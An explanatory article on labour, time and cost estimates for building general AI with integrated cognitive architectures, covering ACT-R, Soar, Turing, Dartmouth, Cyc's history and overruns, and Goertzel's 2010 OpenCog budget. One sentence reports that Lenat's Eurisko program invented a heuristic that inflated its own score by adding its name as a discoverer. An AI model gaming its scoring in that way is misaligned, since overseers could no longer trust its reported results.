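# How long and how much: estimates for building general AI from integrated cognitive architectures

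## What integrated architectures are and what an estimate for one contains

An integrated cognitive architecture is a computer system designed as a whole mind, with several kinds of memory, reasoning, learning, perception and action joined so that each can use what the others produce. Researchers have worked on such systems since the 1970s. Some want to explain human psychology, others want to control a robot, and a smaller number want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can handle the broad range of intellectual tasks that people can. Several of the builders pursuing AGI have estimated how many people, years and dollars it would take. Some of the dates they named have passed without AGI being built, and builders and sceptics disagree about why.

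*An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (Laird, 2022) defines a cognitive architecture as the parts of an intelligent agent that stay the same across tasks, namely its memories, data formats, processes and interfaces. ACT-R and Soar are two of the best-known examples. Psychologists use ACT-R mainly to model human behaviour, while Soar's developers aim at general AI agents.

Both systems run on a short repeating cycle. Perception puts a description of the surroundings into working memory, which also holds the current goals. Procedural memory, a store of rules about how to act, compares its rules with the contents of working memory and selects a single internal action. That action changes working memory, which can set off a search of declarative memory (long-term facts and experiences), a movement, an adjustment of perception or the next action. In models of human behaviour, each selection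 takes about 50 milliseconds. Neither system has a separate module for planning or language, so both abilities have to arise from long sequences of these steps.

### One request, followed through

CogPrime, a design by the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, has many more specialised parts. In *CogPrime*, Goertzel (2012) shows how they should work together by following one request. In a preschool-like room, a teacher tells the system, which has a robotic or virtual body, "Build me something with blocks that I haven't seen before."

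Language processing works out what the sentence means, and the system searches its episodic memory, the record of past events, for earlier block structures that pleased people. The request also activates a goal the programmers put in at the start, which is to please the teacher. The system derives a smaller goal from it, to build something now that this teacher will find both new and appealing. CogPrime allocates attention with an internal currency. Memories and goals related to the blocks receive more of this currency and therefore more processing.

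The system starts planning in an internal simulation, where it can try a structure before building it. It also reasons from uncertain knowledge, for instance that something tall and thin may fall down. Because it has learned from experience that new concepts tend to surprise people, it blends old concepts, discards or sets aside many of the results, and keeps "car-man". If it has no procedure for making an arm out of blocks, it searches for a program that does so, preferring simple ones. As it builds, the system has to coordinate its arm and hand and keep track of how the structure looks. It takes failed attempts apart but can remember them for later use. When the system asks whether the teacher likes the result, the teacher calls it beautiful and asks what it is, and the system answers that it is a car man. The praise strengthens the memories and procedures that led to it.

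Goertzel wrote the scene as a thought experiment about a finished CogPrime. In 2012, the code in OpenCog, the open-source framework that housed the project, covered only part of the design. He also grants that a narrow program for this one task would be far simpler to write. The scene matters to the argument because it illustrates what he calls cognitive synergy, in which components help one another past the points where each would get stuck alone. For example, the search for an arm-making program can use the simulation to evaluate candidates. This dependence also makes progress hard to measure because, by his account, nobody can meaningfully test the design until nearly all of it exists and runs together.

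Smaller integrated systems do run. *Acquiring Grounded Representations of Words with Situated Interactive Instruction* (2025) describes a Soar agent that learns words from a human instructor. Its semantic memory holds general facts, including the links between words and what they refer to. Its procedural memory holds if-then rules for carrying out the action a verb names. Its episodic memory automatically records each interaction, and the agent can review the record of a lesson to work out how to perform the action. The agent does much of what the blocks scene requires, but on a much narrower task.

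### Designed parts and trained parts

A large language model is built differently. Engineers specify a network and an objective, such as predicting the next word, and training on enormous amounts of text sets the network's parameters. *A Cortically Inspired Architecture for Modular Perceptual AI* (2026) gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4, a single network that does well on professional and academic examinations though its design is not based on an established theory of cognition.

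*A Qualitative Comparative Evaluation of Cognitive and Generative Theories* (Rosenbloom, 2025) separates a system's fixed architecture from its "variable content", the knowledge, skills and parameter values that fill it. Cognitive architectures typically have more kinds of memory and learning than generative networks, and some ability to reason about their own reasoning. They hold little content, and people write much of it by hand. A few equations describe a generative network's architecture, but its content can run to trillions of parameters learned from petabytes of data. Rosenbloom concludes that any single generative system covers a far wider range of problems than any single cognitive one.

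Most of the cost of building an integrated architecture is paying people to design the parts, write them and make them work together. In a large training project, much of the money goes to computing power and data, so a staff count leaves out a large share of the cost.

Trained networks do have internal divisions, though. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that mattered most to each of 46 tasks in language, formal reasoning, social reasoning and physical reasoning. Across six models, pairs of tasks from the same domain shared 12.9% of those neurons on average, against 3.0% for pairs from different domains. Disrupting the key neurons for one task cut accuracy on other tasks in its domain by 25.9 percentage points, and on tasks in other domains by 2.5. Nobody designed these divisions, which are by subject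 and do not match the separate stores for facts, events and skills that an architect plans in advance. Some builders now combine the two approaches by using a language model as one component of a cognitive architecture.

### How many architectures there are

There is no complete list of cognitive architectures. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimates that there are around three hundred, at least a third of them active. It identifies 195 from 17 surveys, catalogues and search results, and reviews 84 that were working software and had several peer-reviewed publications and a practical application, with some leeway for the newest. Of the 84, 49 were still under development. The review also collects information on more than 900 practical projects that used the 84 architectures.

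The designs differ even in how they represent knowledge. Symbolic architectures manipulate explicit symbols with rules, which suits planning but works poorly in a changing environment. Emergent architectures spread knowledge across something like a neural network, which makes them more adaptable but harder to inspect. Hybrids of the two form the largest group. The architectures differ as much in purpose. ARDIS inspects surfaces, MusiCog composes and interprets music, and only a small number of projects, among them Soar, ACT-R and CogPrime, explicitly pursue AGI. The boundary of the field is also loose. One list of AGI architectures includes Cyc, a hand-built store of knowledge that is not claimed to have general intelligence.

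So the three hundred architectures represent fewer than three hundred attempts at a general mind. Kotseruba and Tsotsos credited each architecture with every ability that any of its agents had demonstrated, and they warn that a single agent often shows only some of them. More than half of the architectures used simulated visual input instead of a camera.

The survey left out deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, on the ground that it did not yet offer a unified model of intelligence. *The computational evolution of cognitive architectures* (2025), a later book by the same authors, covers the field's move to designs that include deep learning. Researchers also continue to propose new architectures. *Evolving Cognitive Architectures* (2026), for example, starts an agent with built-in reflexes and has it develop through stages like those the psychologist Jean Piaget described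 in children.

### The parts of an estimate

A full estimate for one of these systems names a target, a team, a duration, a cost and a condition. The cost follows from simple arithmetic:

cost = people × yearly cost per person × years + equipment

Suppose twenty people work full-time for five years. That makes 100 person-years, a person-year being one person's full-time work for one year. At $150,000 per person-year, labour comes to $15 million, and $1 million of computers brings the total to $16 million. By the same calculation, forty people working for two and a half years would cost the same. They might not finish in that time, because some work has to wait for other work, and because a system that learns like a child needs teaching after the programmers are done. Goertzel expects to have to parent and educate a finished CogPrime, and adding programmers would not obviously shorten that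 stage.

The condition attached to an estimate is usually some version of "if adequately funded". Estimates often also depend on unstated conditions, most importantly that the design is right and that the team will not have to throw large parts of it away.

The formula doesn't specify what kind of system the $16 million is supposed to buy. It might be a toddler-level system, with the common sense and learning ability of a small child, a system that could enrol at a university and graduate, which is one of the tests of adult-level ability that Goertzel lists, or one that can redesign itself. Goertzel thinks a system able to handle the blocks request would be "not that far" from adult intelligence, but that a lot of work would remain. A price for the toddler-level system therefore doesn't cover the adult-level one unless the builder adds a second figure. In the CogPrime paper, Goertzel estimates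 that refining, implementing and testing the software would take at least dozens of expert person-years, and gives no upper limit. Three dozen would cost $5.4 million at the invented salary.

All of these are project estimates, which are claims about what a particular team could do with a particular design and stated resources. A calendar forecast is a claim about when AGI will exist, regardless of who builds it or how. The two are easy to confuse because both contain a number of years. If the invented team had published its five-year plan in 2010, the plan would not have been a forecast of AGI by 2015, because the five years begin when the money arrives. If another laboratory had then built AGI in 2015 by other means, a forecaster who had named that year would have been right, but the team's plan would have been no better supported than before. Turning a plan into a forecast requires a start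 date, a probability that the plan is funded, without which it goes untested, and a probability that the design works.

### Sixty workers and ten men

Estimates of the labour needed to build an intelligent machine predate integrated architectures. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) asked what it would take to program a computer to play the imitation game, in which an interrogator types questions and tries to tell the machine from a person. He said he would be surprised if satisfactory play needed more than a billion binary digits of storage, and he estimated that he wrote about a thousand digits of program a day. He concluded that about sixty workers, working steadily for fifty years, might finish the job.

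Producing a billion digits at a thousand a day over fifty years, with no days off, would take about 55 people, which Turing presumably rounded up to sixty. Sixty people working for fifty years is 3,000 person-years, or $450 million at the invented salary above. Turing seems to have set the fifty years first and calculated the number of workers from that, since he had already named the end of the century as the time to try the experiment.

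Turing's figure of 3,000 person-years was an estimate of the labour needed to write out an adult's conversational ability by hand, provided "nothing went into the wastepaper basket". He had no team, budget or architecture. He raised the figure largely to set it aside, remarking that a faster method seemed desirable. He proposed programming a child's mind and then educating it, a plan to which the original estimate did not apply. For this plan he offered only the hope that the child program would be easy to write and a rough guess that educating it would take about as much work as educating a human child.

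Five years later, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) sought funding for a "2 month, 10 man study" in *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*. That is 20 person-months, or one and two-thirds person-years. They started from the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can in principle be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it, but for the summer they promised only a "significant advance" on one or more of a list of problems that included language, forming abstractions and self-improvement. They did not offer a complete mind or a design for joining the solutions together. Like Turing, they thought programming held the field back more than hardware did, and on that view labour is the natural thing to count.

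McCarthy and colleagues' budget had the same components as the later ones. It allowed $1,200 in salary for each faculty-level participant, equivalent to $7,200 a year. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, McCarthy requested $13,500 from the Rockefeller Foundation for the two months. Robert Morison, the foundation's director of biological and medical research, offered $7,500 for five weeks, a little over half the estimated money and time.

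## Cyc and the attempt to count the knowledge needed

In 1984 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat began a project to write out by hand a large part of an adult's knowledge, an approach Turing had set aside. Cyc, named after "encyclopedia", is a store of hand-written statements about the everyday world, together with programs that reason from them. It has no senses or body, but it counts as an attempt at general AI because Lenat expected that, once it knew enough, it would learn the rest by reading and then do research of its own. He and his colleagues published an estimate of the work in 1985, and the project ran long enough to compare the estimate with what happened.

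### Two programs that ran out of ideas

*Cyc*, Liu's obituary for the project, traces Lenat's view to two programs he had written earlier. AM (the Automated Mathematician), his 1976 doctoral project, began with 115 concepts from set theory and about 250 heuristics, or rules of thumb, such as "if a concept has very few examples, try a more general one". AM kept a list of tasks, scored each by how worthwhile it looked, and always took the one with the highest score. Carrying out a task could create a new concept or add tasks to the list. In this way AM arrived at the natural numbers, the primes and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. It then drifted into elementary arithmetic and stopped, with no high-scoring tasks left on its list.

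Lenat used a rough count to explain why AM stopped making discoveries. Each discovery drew on about two dozen heuristics, and each heuristic contributed to about two dozen discoveries, so there were about as many discoveries as heuristics. Because AM could not invent new heuristics, it could make only a fixed number of discoveries.

Lenat's next program, Eurisko, could invent heuristics. It became famous for designing a fleet that won a 1981 tournament of the space-battle game Traveller, and another that won in 1982 after the organisers had changed the rules. Lenat checked its results every morning and deleted the heuristics he thought were bad, and he credited the victory 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. The program also found ways to cheat. One heuristic it invented earned almost the maximum score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever Eurisko found a promising conjecture.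 Like its predecessor, Eurisko eventually stopped making discoveries, because its rules for inventing rules stopped working after a dozen or so uses.

People don't seem to run out of ideas like this. Lenat thought this was because they can draw analogies from a huge, untidy stock of ordinary knowledge, which the programs lacked. A doctor who is stuck on an infection, for example, can think of it as an invading army and try to contain it, but only if the doctor knows something about armies. Lenat saw the same lack of knowledge elsewhere in AI. In WIRED's *CYC-O* (1994), he recalled noticing in about 1983 that almost every branch of the field was hitting "the same brick wall". The standard example was expert systems, which apply rules collected from human specialists. A medical one might conclude that a rusty car had measles because its rules linked reddish spots to the disease.

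The evidence from AM is weaker than this account suggests. In 1984, Ritchie and Hanna argued that Lenat had not described the program well enough for anyone to reproduce it, and that its method of choosing tasks was probably more complicated than he had claimed. Lenat and Brown replied that most of the complaints rested on misreadings, though they admitted some real inconsistencies and agreed that the code should have been available. They also conceded that a good deal of mathematical knowledge was built into parts of AM that Lenat had treated as trivial. AM wrote its concepts as short programs in the language Lisp, and small changes to a Lisp program often produce another sensible piece of mathematics. AM may therefore have stopped because it had used up the knowledge Lenat had unknowingly built in, and it doesn't follow that knowing about armies and rusty cars would have kept it going.

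### The case for entering knowledge by hand

Lenat had a better argument, which does not depend on AM or Eurisko. In *CYC*, Lenat (1995) asks how a reader knows who "they" are in "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence". Here "they" are the police, but if "feared" is changed to "advocated", "they" are the demonstrators. The grammar is the same in both versions, so the reader has to know a little about police and demonstrations to work out who is meant. A program therefore needs everyday knowledge to understand text, but it would have to understand text to pick up that knowledge by reading. Lenat thought machine learning had the same difficulty, because learning takes place at the edge of what the learner already knows.

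Lenat proposed to break the circle by having people type in enough knowledge to start the process, which he compared to priming a pump. At first, the staff would enter every fact themselves. Later, Cyc would partly interpret a sentence and a person would correct it. Each correction would make the next sentence easier to interpret, until Cyc no longer needed the person.

The proposal was attractive because it turned a scientific problem into a labour problem. An encyclopedia has a known number of articles, and a manager can measure how fast people enter them, whereas nobody could say how many years it would take to discover a general theory of learning. Lenat and his colleagues believed that researchers had understood representation and inference well enough for years, but that nobody had entered the knowledge.

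Language models later learned from text to work out what pronouns like these refer to, without a hand-entered foundation of knowledge. In 1984 no such counterexample existed, and many programs had failed in the way Lenat described.

### The 1985 plan and its arithmetic

According to Stanford Magazine, the work was far more than one professor and a few graduate students could do, and Lenat found the money at the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC), a consortium that American companies had set up because they feared Japanese competition. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd's *CYC* (1985), written at MCC, set out a programme of roughly ten years.

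Cyc's developers used a one-volume desk encyclopedia of about 30,000 articles as their measure of general knowledge. They planned for a small group of researchers to encode 400 articles first, each of a different type. Between 1988 and 1993, 10 to 50 lightly trained "knowledge enterers" would add the remaining 99% by copying the most similar existing entry and editing it. To enter Britannia metal, for instance, someone would copy the entry for pewter and change whatever differs between the two alloys.

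The team had already tried the procedure on the three-sentence article about coke, the fuel. They first recorded the stated facts in a "frame", a form with slots for properties such as colour and ingredients. Coke is hard for a solid fuel but not compared with diamond, so they had to replace the slot for hardness with one for relative hardness. Next they moved each fact up to the most general frame for which it held, and much of what they had written about smelting ended up under processes in general. Then they wrote down the article's unstated assumptions: that half a piece of coke is still coke, that people burn fuel to release energy at a chosen time and place, and that nobody would make coke from coal unless it were worth more than the coal.

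Longer articles also left facts for readers to infer between sentences. Someone who reads that Napoleon died on St. Helena and that Wellington was saddened infers that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard the news. To explain why the news would reach him, the team ended up encoding a hierarchy of human motives, including curiosity and self-importance.

The estimate itself takes one line. Most articles are a paragraph long, and Lenat and colleagues assumed that one enterer would encode one paragraph a day:

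30,000 paragraphs ÷ about 200 working days a year = about 150 person-years

The estimate works out to an average of thirty enterers over the five years from 1988 to 1993, well within the planned range. It leaves out the researchers, who were to enter the first 1% of the articles and half of the common-sense knowledge at a much slower pace. It also depends on article length. The 400 sample articles came to about 1,000 paragraphs, or two and a half each, and if the whole encyclopedia had averaged that length, the same rate would have given 375 person-years.

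A more important assumption was that articles would need fewer new common-sense frames as the work went on. In the autumn of 1985 each new article required dozens. Lenat and colleagues guessed that after a few thousand articles the number would settle at about 0.1, because the work on lions, for example, would already have supplied nearly everything needed for panthers. The plan depended on this decline, because the full encyclopedia would add about 3,000 frames at 0.1 per article, but at a dozen per article lightly trained staff would have to invent 360,000.

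Unlike most documents of its kind, the plan defines what would count as failure. If the 400 article types were not within reach after a few years, the team would rethink the entire project. If most of the encyclopedia was still missing after about a decade, that would call for "serious replanning", perhaps with more enterers. Machine reading was another possible remedy at that point, since Cyc could use it to take in some of the articles that people had not reached, but the estimate of 150 person-years did not depend on it.

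### How the estimate changed

Some sources give a figure of 350 person-years and date it to 1986. The date alone doesn't show that there was a second plan, because bibliographies disagree about the year of the paper describing the first, and one lists it as Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1986). That paper's section on feasibility gives 150 person-years, not 350. Longer articles, or a count that included the researchers, could each bring the total to about 350, but only the 150 figure comes with a calculation.

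Halfway through the decade, Lenat and Ramanathan Guha, his main collaborator on the design, argued in *CYC* (1990) that the project might conclude within five more years. By then, Liu recounts, the team had decided that Cyc needed an encyclopedia's articles less than the knowledge they leave out because every reader already has it. This change made sense, but it left the project without the fixed list of 30,000 items on which the estimate was based.

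Researchers got a substitute total by estimating how many concepts an educated adult has. Liu reports several estimates that Lenat and the AI researcher Edward Feigenbaum collected in 1991, which seemed to agree on about a million. The computer scientist Alan Kay multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 concepts each and got 900,000. Marvin Minsky, one of the Dartmouth organisers, assumed 200,000 waking hours before the age of 21 and four new concepts an hour, and got 800,000. But twenty-one years contain only about 184,000 hours, including sleep. With sixteen waking hours a day, Minsky's method gives about 490,000. The agreement is of little use in any case, because each estimate includes a number that somebody picked, and because most of the labour goes into connecting concepts.

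Liu also finds a claim from this period that Cyc held a million assertions, and that these were 0.1% of common sense. The pump would need 10% to 50%. Taken literally, that means 100 million to 500 million assertions, more than a staff of a few dozen could type by 1995. The five-year schedule made sense only if a much faster method replaced typing along the way.

In 1995, Lenat reported that Cyc had taken a hundred person-years since 1984 and contained about a million hand-written axioms, the same number as five years earlier. The team had spent part of that time rebuilding the system. They replaced the frames of the coke example with a richer logical language, because frames could not easily express a statement such as "Israel believes the U.S. wanted" something. They dropped numerical degrees of certainty, which became unmanageable once dozens of people were making them up. They also sorted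 the assertions into contexts, so that "you can see people's noses" would not contradict a statement about total darkness. So AI researchers in 1985 had not understood representation well enough for the remaining work to be mainly data entry.

Still, a hundred person-years is less than the 150 planned in 1985, which excluded the researchers, so the labour had not overrun by this date. At 2,000 working hours a year, the labour comes to 12 minutes per axiom, including design and rebuilding. Lenat later estimated that writing and debugging a single rule took about 80 minutes, so most of the million axioms must have been much simpler, such as "surgeons are doctors".

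Lenat now described a million axioms as the critical mass he had been aiming for since the early 1980s, with reading and machine learning to take over from the mid-1990s. Cyc had a million axioms when he wrote this, in the mid-1990s. He wrote that the project was "moving toward the transition point" and that his hopes for the next ten years were very high. In the same article he recalled that he and Mary Shepherd had started out knowing they had little chance of success, though the 1985 plan gave only a cost for the attempt and no odds that it would work.

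### The outcome

Cycorp, a company run by Lenat, took over the project from MCC in the mid-1990s and relied on government and business contracts for income. Wood's *The Cost of Common Sense* reports that the company had 54 employees when it was ten years old and sold services mainly to pay for Cyc's long development. According to MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat, who died in 2023, considered Cyc ready for commercial use after 31 years. He called it "done", meaning that most of what remained to add belonged to special fields such as finance or cancer medicine.

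| Date | Effort | Assertions | What Lenat expected next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985, plan | 150 person-years, enterers only | none given; 30,000 articles | an encoded encyclopedia in about ten years |
| 1990 | | about 1 million | a possible end within five years |
| 1995 | 100 person-years spent | about 1 million | reading and learning within ten years |
| 2001–02 | 600 person-years and $60 million spent | about 1.5 million | 100 million assertions by 2007 |
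| 2022 | 2,000 person-years and $200 million spent | about 30 million | |

The figures of 600 person-years and $60 million come from Stanford Magazine. The assertion counts for 1990, 2001 and 2022 and the final cost come from Liu. The totals are consistent. Both costs work out to $100,000 per person-year, and 2,000 person-years over 38 years is an average staff of 53, almost exactly what Wood found.

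The final effort was about 13 times the 150 person-years estimated in 1985, and a little under 6 times the unexplained figure of 350. The 31 years to the 2016 announcement were about three times the planned decade. Effort overran by a larger factor than time because the staff also grew.

These ratios need two corrections, in opposite directions. Cycorp's staff spent part of their time on customers' projects, so 2,000 person-years overstates the effort that went into common sense. But if the target is a system that learns by reading, Cyc never reached it, and the ratios reflect only the effort Lenat had used when the counting stopped. Nobody knows how much effort finishing would have taken. The sponsors funded the plan's full decade, so a shortage of money doesn't explain why the change hadn't happened by 1995.

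### Entering the knowledge, and learning to read

People took longer to enter the assertions than Lenat had hoped, and they had to redesign the language as they worked, but they eventually entered 30 million, far more than the one million he had called a critical mass. Cyc did not then switch to learning by reading.

The rate of entry shows fairly clearly that Cyc had not begun to read for itself. Up to 1995 the project produced about 10,000 assertions per person-year. Between 2002 and 2022 it added some 28.5 million in 1,400 person-years, or about 20,000 per person-year. Learning by reading should have raised the rate a hundredfold or more. Instead it doubled in a quarter of a century, which is the kind of gain that practice and better software bring. Liu suspects that even some of this gain came from easier material, because a customer's written business rules are simpler to formalise than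 what everybody knows.

By 2001 the staff could teach Cyc some things in English. Lenat then planned to have internet volunteers add ten million assertions in 2002, and he expected Cyc to have learned everything people collectively know by about 2011. Cycorp released part of the knowledge base to the public and later an online game in which players judged whether statements were true. But the volunteers and players were still supplying knowledge by hand, and the expected large increase in assertions never came.

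The proposed threshold kept changing. A 1991 press report put it at ten million facts, in 1995 it was a million axioms, and in 2001 Lenat gave 100 million as the amount a typical person knows. Cyc passed the two smaller numbers without any visible change in how it learned. A defender could argue that the threshold was real but higher than Lenat had thought. If no total would have counted against the theory, though, the number of assertions never measured how near Cyc was to the goal.

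Lenat himself gave a good reason to distrust the count. Cyc included about a thousand occupations, and one general assertion, that different occupations are more or less separate, replaced a million statements like "doctors are rarely plumbers". Lenat therefore called the exact number of assertions "a red herring". He wanted to build Cyc as quickly as possible, not to maximize or minimize the number of axioms. But the same reasoning makes it impossible to say what fraction of common sense a million assertions represents, and therefore to calculate how many person-years remain.

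Critics disagreed about how much of Cyc's approach to discard. The machine-learning researcher Pedro Domingos called Cyc a "catastrophic failure" because it needed endless hand-made knowledge and could not develop on its own. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called it a "magnificent experiment" and thought it had shown the need to go beyond logic, though he had never managed to use Cyc himself. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, did not expect anyone to use Cyc as it stood, but argued that someone still had to get machines to represent and reason about common sense. Marcus was defending the goal, which could be pursued by other methods, whereas the 1985 estimate was of the effort Cyc's method would take.

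Lenat did not think there was a quicker route. He wrote in 1995 that language understanding and machine learning would probably never scale up without a base like Cyc. He was more cautious about whether useful applications needed Cyc, saying that nobody knew and that experience would settle it. Cycorp made the question harder to settle than necessary. Liu found that Cyc never took part in public benchmarks, that outside researchers hardly used it, and that its known commercial applications relied on standard methods that other companies also sold. The company supported itself for decades, which is rare for a small technology firm, but its customers were paying for ordinary database and expert-system work. Its revenue is therefore not evidence that the thirty million assertions had given Cyc common sense.

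## The OpenCog case for a five-year, $25 million project

Unlike Lenat, who thought AI was missing knowledge, CogPrime's designer, Ben Goertzel, thought the field already had most of the parts it needed but had not yet joined them properly. In October 2010, just after finishing the last chapter of a 900-page book on the design, he published a budget for building it. He was willing to bet that with 33 people and $25 million he could have a toddler-level system in five years.

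He had been giving such figures since at least 2006. The sums and targets changed a good deal, but the figures always depended on somebody paying for the work.

### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel dates the design to about 1996. He and his colleagues prototyped parts of it at Webmind Inc., a briefly well-funded company where he had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. He later valued the work partly because it taught him what not to do.

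From 2001, work on the design continued at Novamente LLC, a small software company with several of its programmers in Brazil. In a talk, Goertzel (2007) described the Novamente system as a spare-time project that had only recently gained three full-time staff. The company earned money by using parts of the system in consulting work for customers including the US National Institutes of Health and the Army's Intelligence and Security Command. These customers wanted fairly simple pattern mining or language analysis, and none had offered to pay for a system that could reflect on itself.

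OpenCog, an open-source software framework, followed. In 2008 the Singularity Institute, a non-profit organisation concerned with advanced AI, paid some of the people working on it, Novamente paid others, and the rest were volunteers. CogPrime is one design for a mind that programmers can build with OpenCog. The design has survived several changes of name and one complete change of software. Goertzel (2017), in *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy*, called it PrimeAGI, while *OpenCog Hyperon* (2023), which describes the framework's successor, returns to the name "CogPrime" and maintains that the design still applies.

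### One store and six kinds of memory

CogPrime keeps most of its knowledge in a single network, the Atomspace. *CogPrime Overview* (Goertzel, 2012) describes this network as a set of nodes and links, together called Atoms. A link can join more than two nodes or point to another link. To record that cats eat mice, the system links the relation "eat" to an ordered list containing "cat" and "mouse". Another kind of link restricts a statement to a context. Goertzel's example records that Ben Goertzel is incompetent in the context of golf.

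Every Atom has a truth value and an attention value. The truth value gives a probability and the weight of evidence behind it, so the system can treat a probability of 0.8 based on five observations differently from the same probability based on five thousand. The attention value gives the Atom's short-term and long-term importance. Importance spreads from one Atom to associated Atoms, a little like activity in a neural network.

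The same network can therefore hold knowledge both as explicit statements and as patterns of Atoms that tend to become important together. Goertzel calls a memory stored in both forms "glocal". The concept of a tower, for example, would have a small "key" of a few facts and the best-known examples, and a much larger "map" of loosely connected images, events and building procedures. If the system lost the key, it could reconstruct most of it from the map.

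Goertzel gives each kind of memory a process suited to it. A single kind of memory with a single learning method could in principle do everything, but he argues that it would be far too slow on real computers.

| Memory | What it holds | Main process |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative | facts and general statements | PLN (Probabilistic Logic Networks), which reasons from uncertain statements |
| Procedural | ways of doing things, stored as small programs | MOSES, which evolves programs by varying and combining the better ones |
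| Episodic | remembered and imagined events | an internal simulation of the world |
| Sensory | what the system perceives | a layered neural network such as DeSTIN |
| Attentional | what deserves processing time and storage | ECAN, the internal economy that distributes importance |
| Intentional | goals | PLN, which derives smaller goals, and ECAN, which divides attention among them |

The different memories come together when the system decides what to do. CogPrime represents such decisions in the form

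context ∧ procedure → goal

with a probability attached. It means that if the context holds and the system carries out the procedure, it can expect to reach the goal with that probability. Suppose a virtual dog wants to please its owner, who has just said "fetch" with a ball lying nearby. The context and the goal are known, and MOSES searches for a procedure. If the dog is hungry and knows that begging has worked before, it has the procedure and the goal, and PLN looks for a context in which begging is likely to work again, probably one with a friendly person in it. To estimate the probability that a particular person will hand over food, the dog can look through its memories of earlier requests.

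These rules resemble the if-then rules in Soar and ACT-R. The main differences are that each has a measure of uncertainty, and that the system can store a rule with a term missing and leave that term to any process that can fill it in.

### How a stuck process gets help

When a program reasons or searches, the number of possibilities tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. If it has ten ways to continue at each step, there are 100,000 possible chains of five steps, and faster hardware allows only a few steps more. Goertzel's remedy is cognitive synergy. *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021) states two requirements for it. Each process must detect when it lacks the information to continue, and must then be able to get information from processes that deal with other kinds of knowledge.

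Goertzel gives the example of a robot in a preschool trying to work out whether Bob, a new playmate, is likely to become a regular visitor. PLN works backwards from the question. It lists the combinations of inference rules and stored facts that might produce an answer, and estimates each one's chance of success from similar past inferences. If a combination looks promising, PLN repeats the procedure on whatever that combination requires. In this case the robot knows very little about Bob, and PLN has tried the reasonable options without reaching a confident conclusion.

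PLN can now give MOSES two lists, one of people who have become regular visitors and one of people who have not. MOSES searches for a program that tells the two groups apart, and might find that older men wearing ties seldom become regulars. The system translates this program into a logical rule and passes it back to PLN. If Bob is an older man in a tie, the rule applies directly. If he is wearing a tuxedo, the rule does not strictly apply, but PLN can infer that Bob probably won't come often because a tuxedo is a similar kind of formal dress.

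The answer in the tuxedo case depends on both PLN and MOSES, since PLN had no rule to start from and the program that MOSES found covers only ties. The system could also have helped PLN by inventing a new concept related to Bob or to regular visitors and restarting the inference, or by running simulations and counting how often someone like Bob came back.

Asking for help takes time, and translating knowledge from one form to another can be expensive. Goertzel therefore defines synergy by comparing the costs of different routes to the same result. In simplified form, two processes have synergy when

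cost of translating the problem + cost of solving it elsewhere + cost of translating the answer back < cost of carrying on alone

He hoped that the formal version, which uses a branch of mathematics called category theory, would lead to theorems about synergy and ways to measure it in a given design. The playmate example shows that a handover makes sense in principle, but it gives no figures for the resources involved. The budget depends on handovers using few resources and succeeding most of the time, in a system with six kinds of memory running at once. *Cognitive Synergy between Procedural and Declarative Learning* (Goertzel, Pitt and colleagues, 2011), a conference paper, presented the idea as a hypothesis.

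### The October 2010 budget

Goertzel described his 2010 team as the minimum for reasonably fast progress.

| Role | People |
|---|---|
| AI programmers | 10 |
| Programmers for the underlying software, to run OpenCog on many machines | 5 |
| Robotics | 5 |
| Virtual world | 5 |
| System administrator | 1 |
| Software testers | 2 |
| Project manager | 1 |
| Documentation (a "Minister of Information") | 1 |
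| Goertzel and his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin, coordinating | 2 |
| Business manager | 1 |
| **Total** | **33** |

He allowed an average of $130,000 a year for each person, including overheads. This assumed an American city with lower costs than Silicon Valley, and pay close to market rates. Goertzel did not want to staff the project with new graduates, and experienced people often have families and mortgages. The rest is multiplication:

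33 people × $130,000 = $4.29 million a year

$4.29 million + about $0.7 million for computers and an office = $5 million a year

$5 million × 5 years = $25 million

Goertzel wrote that the project would need a robotics team if it used robots and a virtual-world team if it used a virtual world, but his estimate included both. A project that used only a virtual world would need 28 people and save $650,000 a year in salaries, or $3.25 million over the five years.

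The labour comes to 165 person-years, slightly more than the 150 that Lenat and his colleagues had planned for their knowledge enterers in 1985. Most of it, 105 person-years, goes to the underlying software, a body or world for the toddler, and running the project. The ten AI programmers and two coordinators supply the other 60, if the coordinators work only on the mind. That figure is consistent with the minimum of "dozens" that Goertzel gave in 2012.

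The five-year estimate is the least supported number. Goertzel did not derive it from a list of tasks, and he called it a bet. He thought the work might take three years, or seven to eight. With the same staff and annual budget, three years would mean 99 person-years and $15 million, and eight years would mean 264 person-years and $40 million, so the $25 million covers only the middle case. If the toddler-level AI was late, he was sure that five years of progress would be impressive enough to persuade funders to continue at the same rate or a higher one. Investors therefore had reason to expect that the $25 million might be a first instalment.

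He also estimated that the project would cost about $35 million in Silicon Valley and about $13 million in Brazil or China, where OpenCog already had people. Moving to Brazil or China would save only about half of the $25 million because staff from richer countries would still have expenses at home. He thought he could reduce the total to $10 million, or $2 million a year, by hiring more people locally for jobs such as systems programming and work on the virtual world.

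Goertzel wanted at least about half the team to have worked on OpenCog or Novamente before, because newcomers would lose too much time learning the system. For a team of 33, that means about 17 people with experience of unusual, little-used software. He believed that former colleagues would come back for a well-funded project. The cheapest version, at $10 million, relies more on training new people, but he allowed no extra time for this and gave it the same five years.

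### How the figures changed

Goertzel wrote in 2010 that his answer had hardly changed in five years and probably wouldn't change much in the next five. The annual sums he named do stay within a factor of about seven of one another, but what he expected the money to achieve varied much more.

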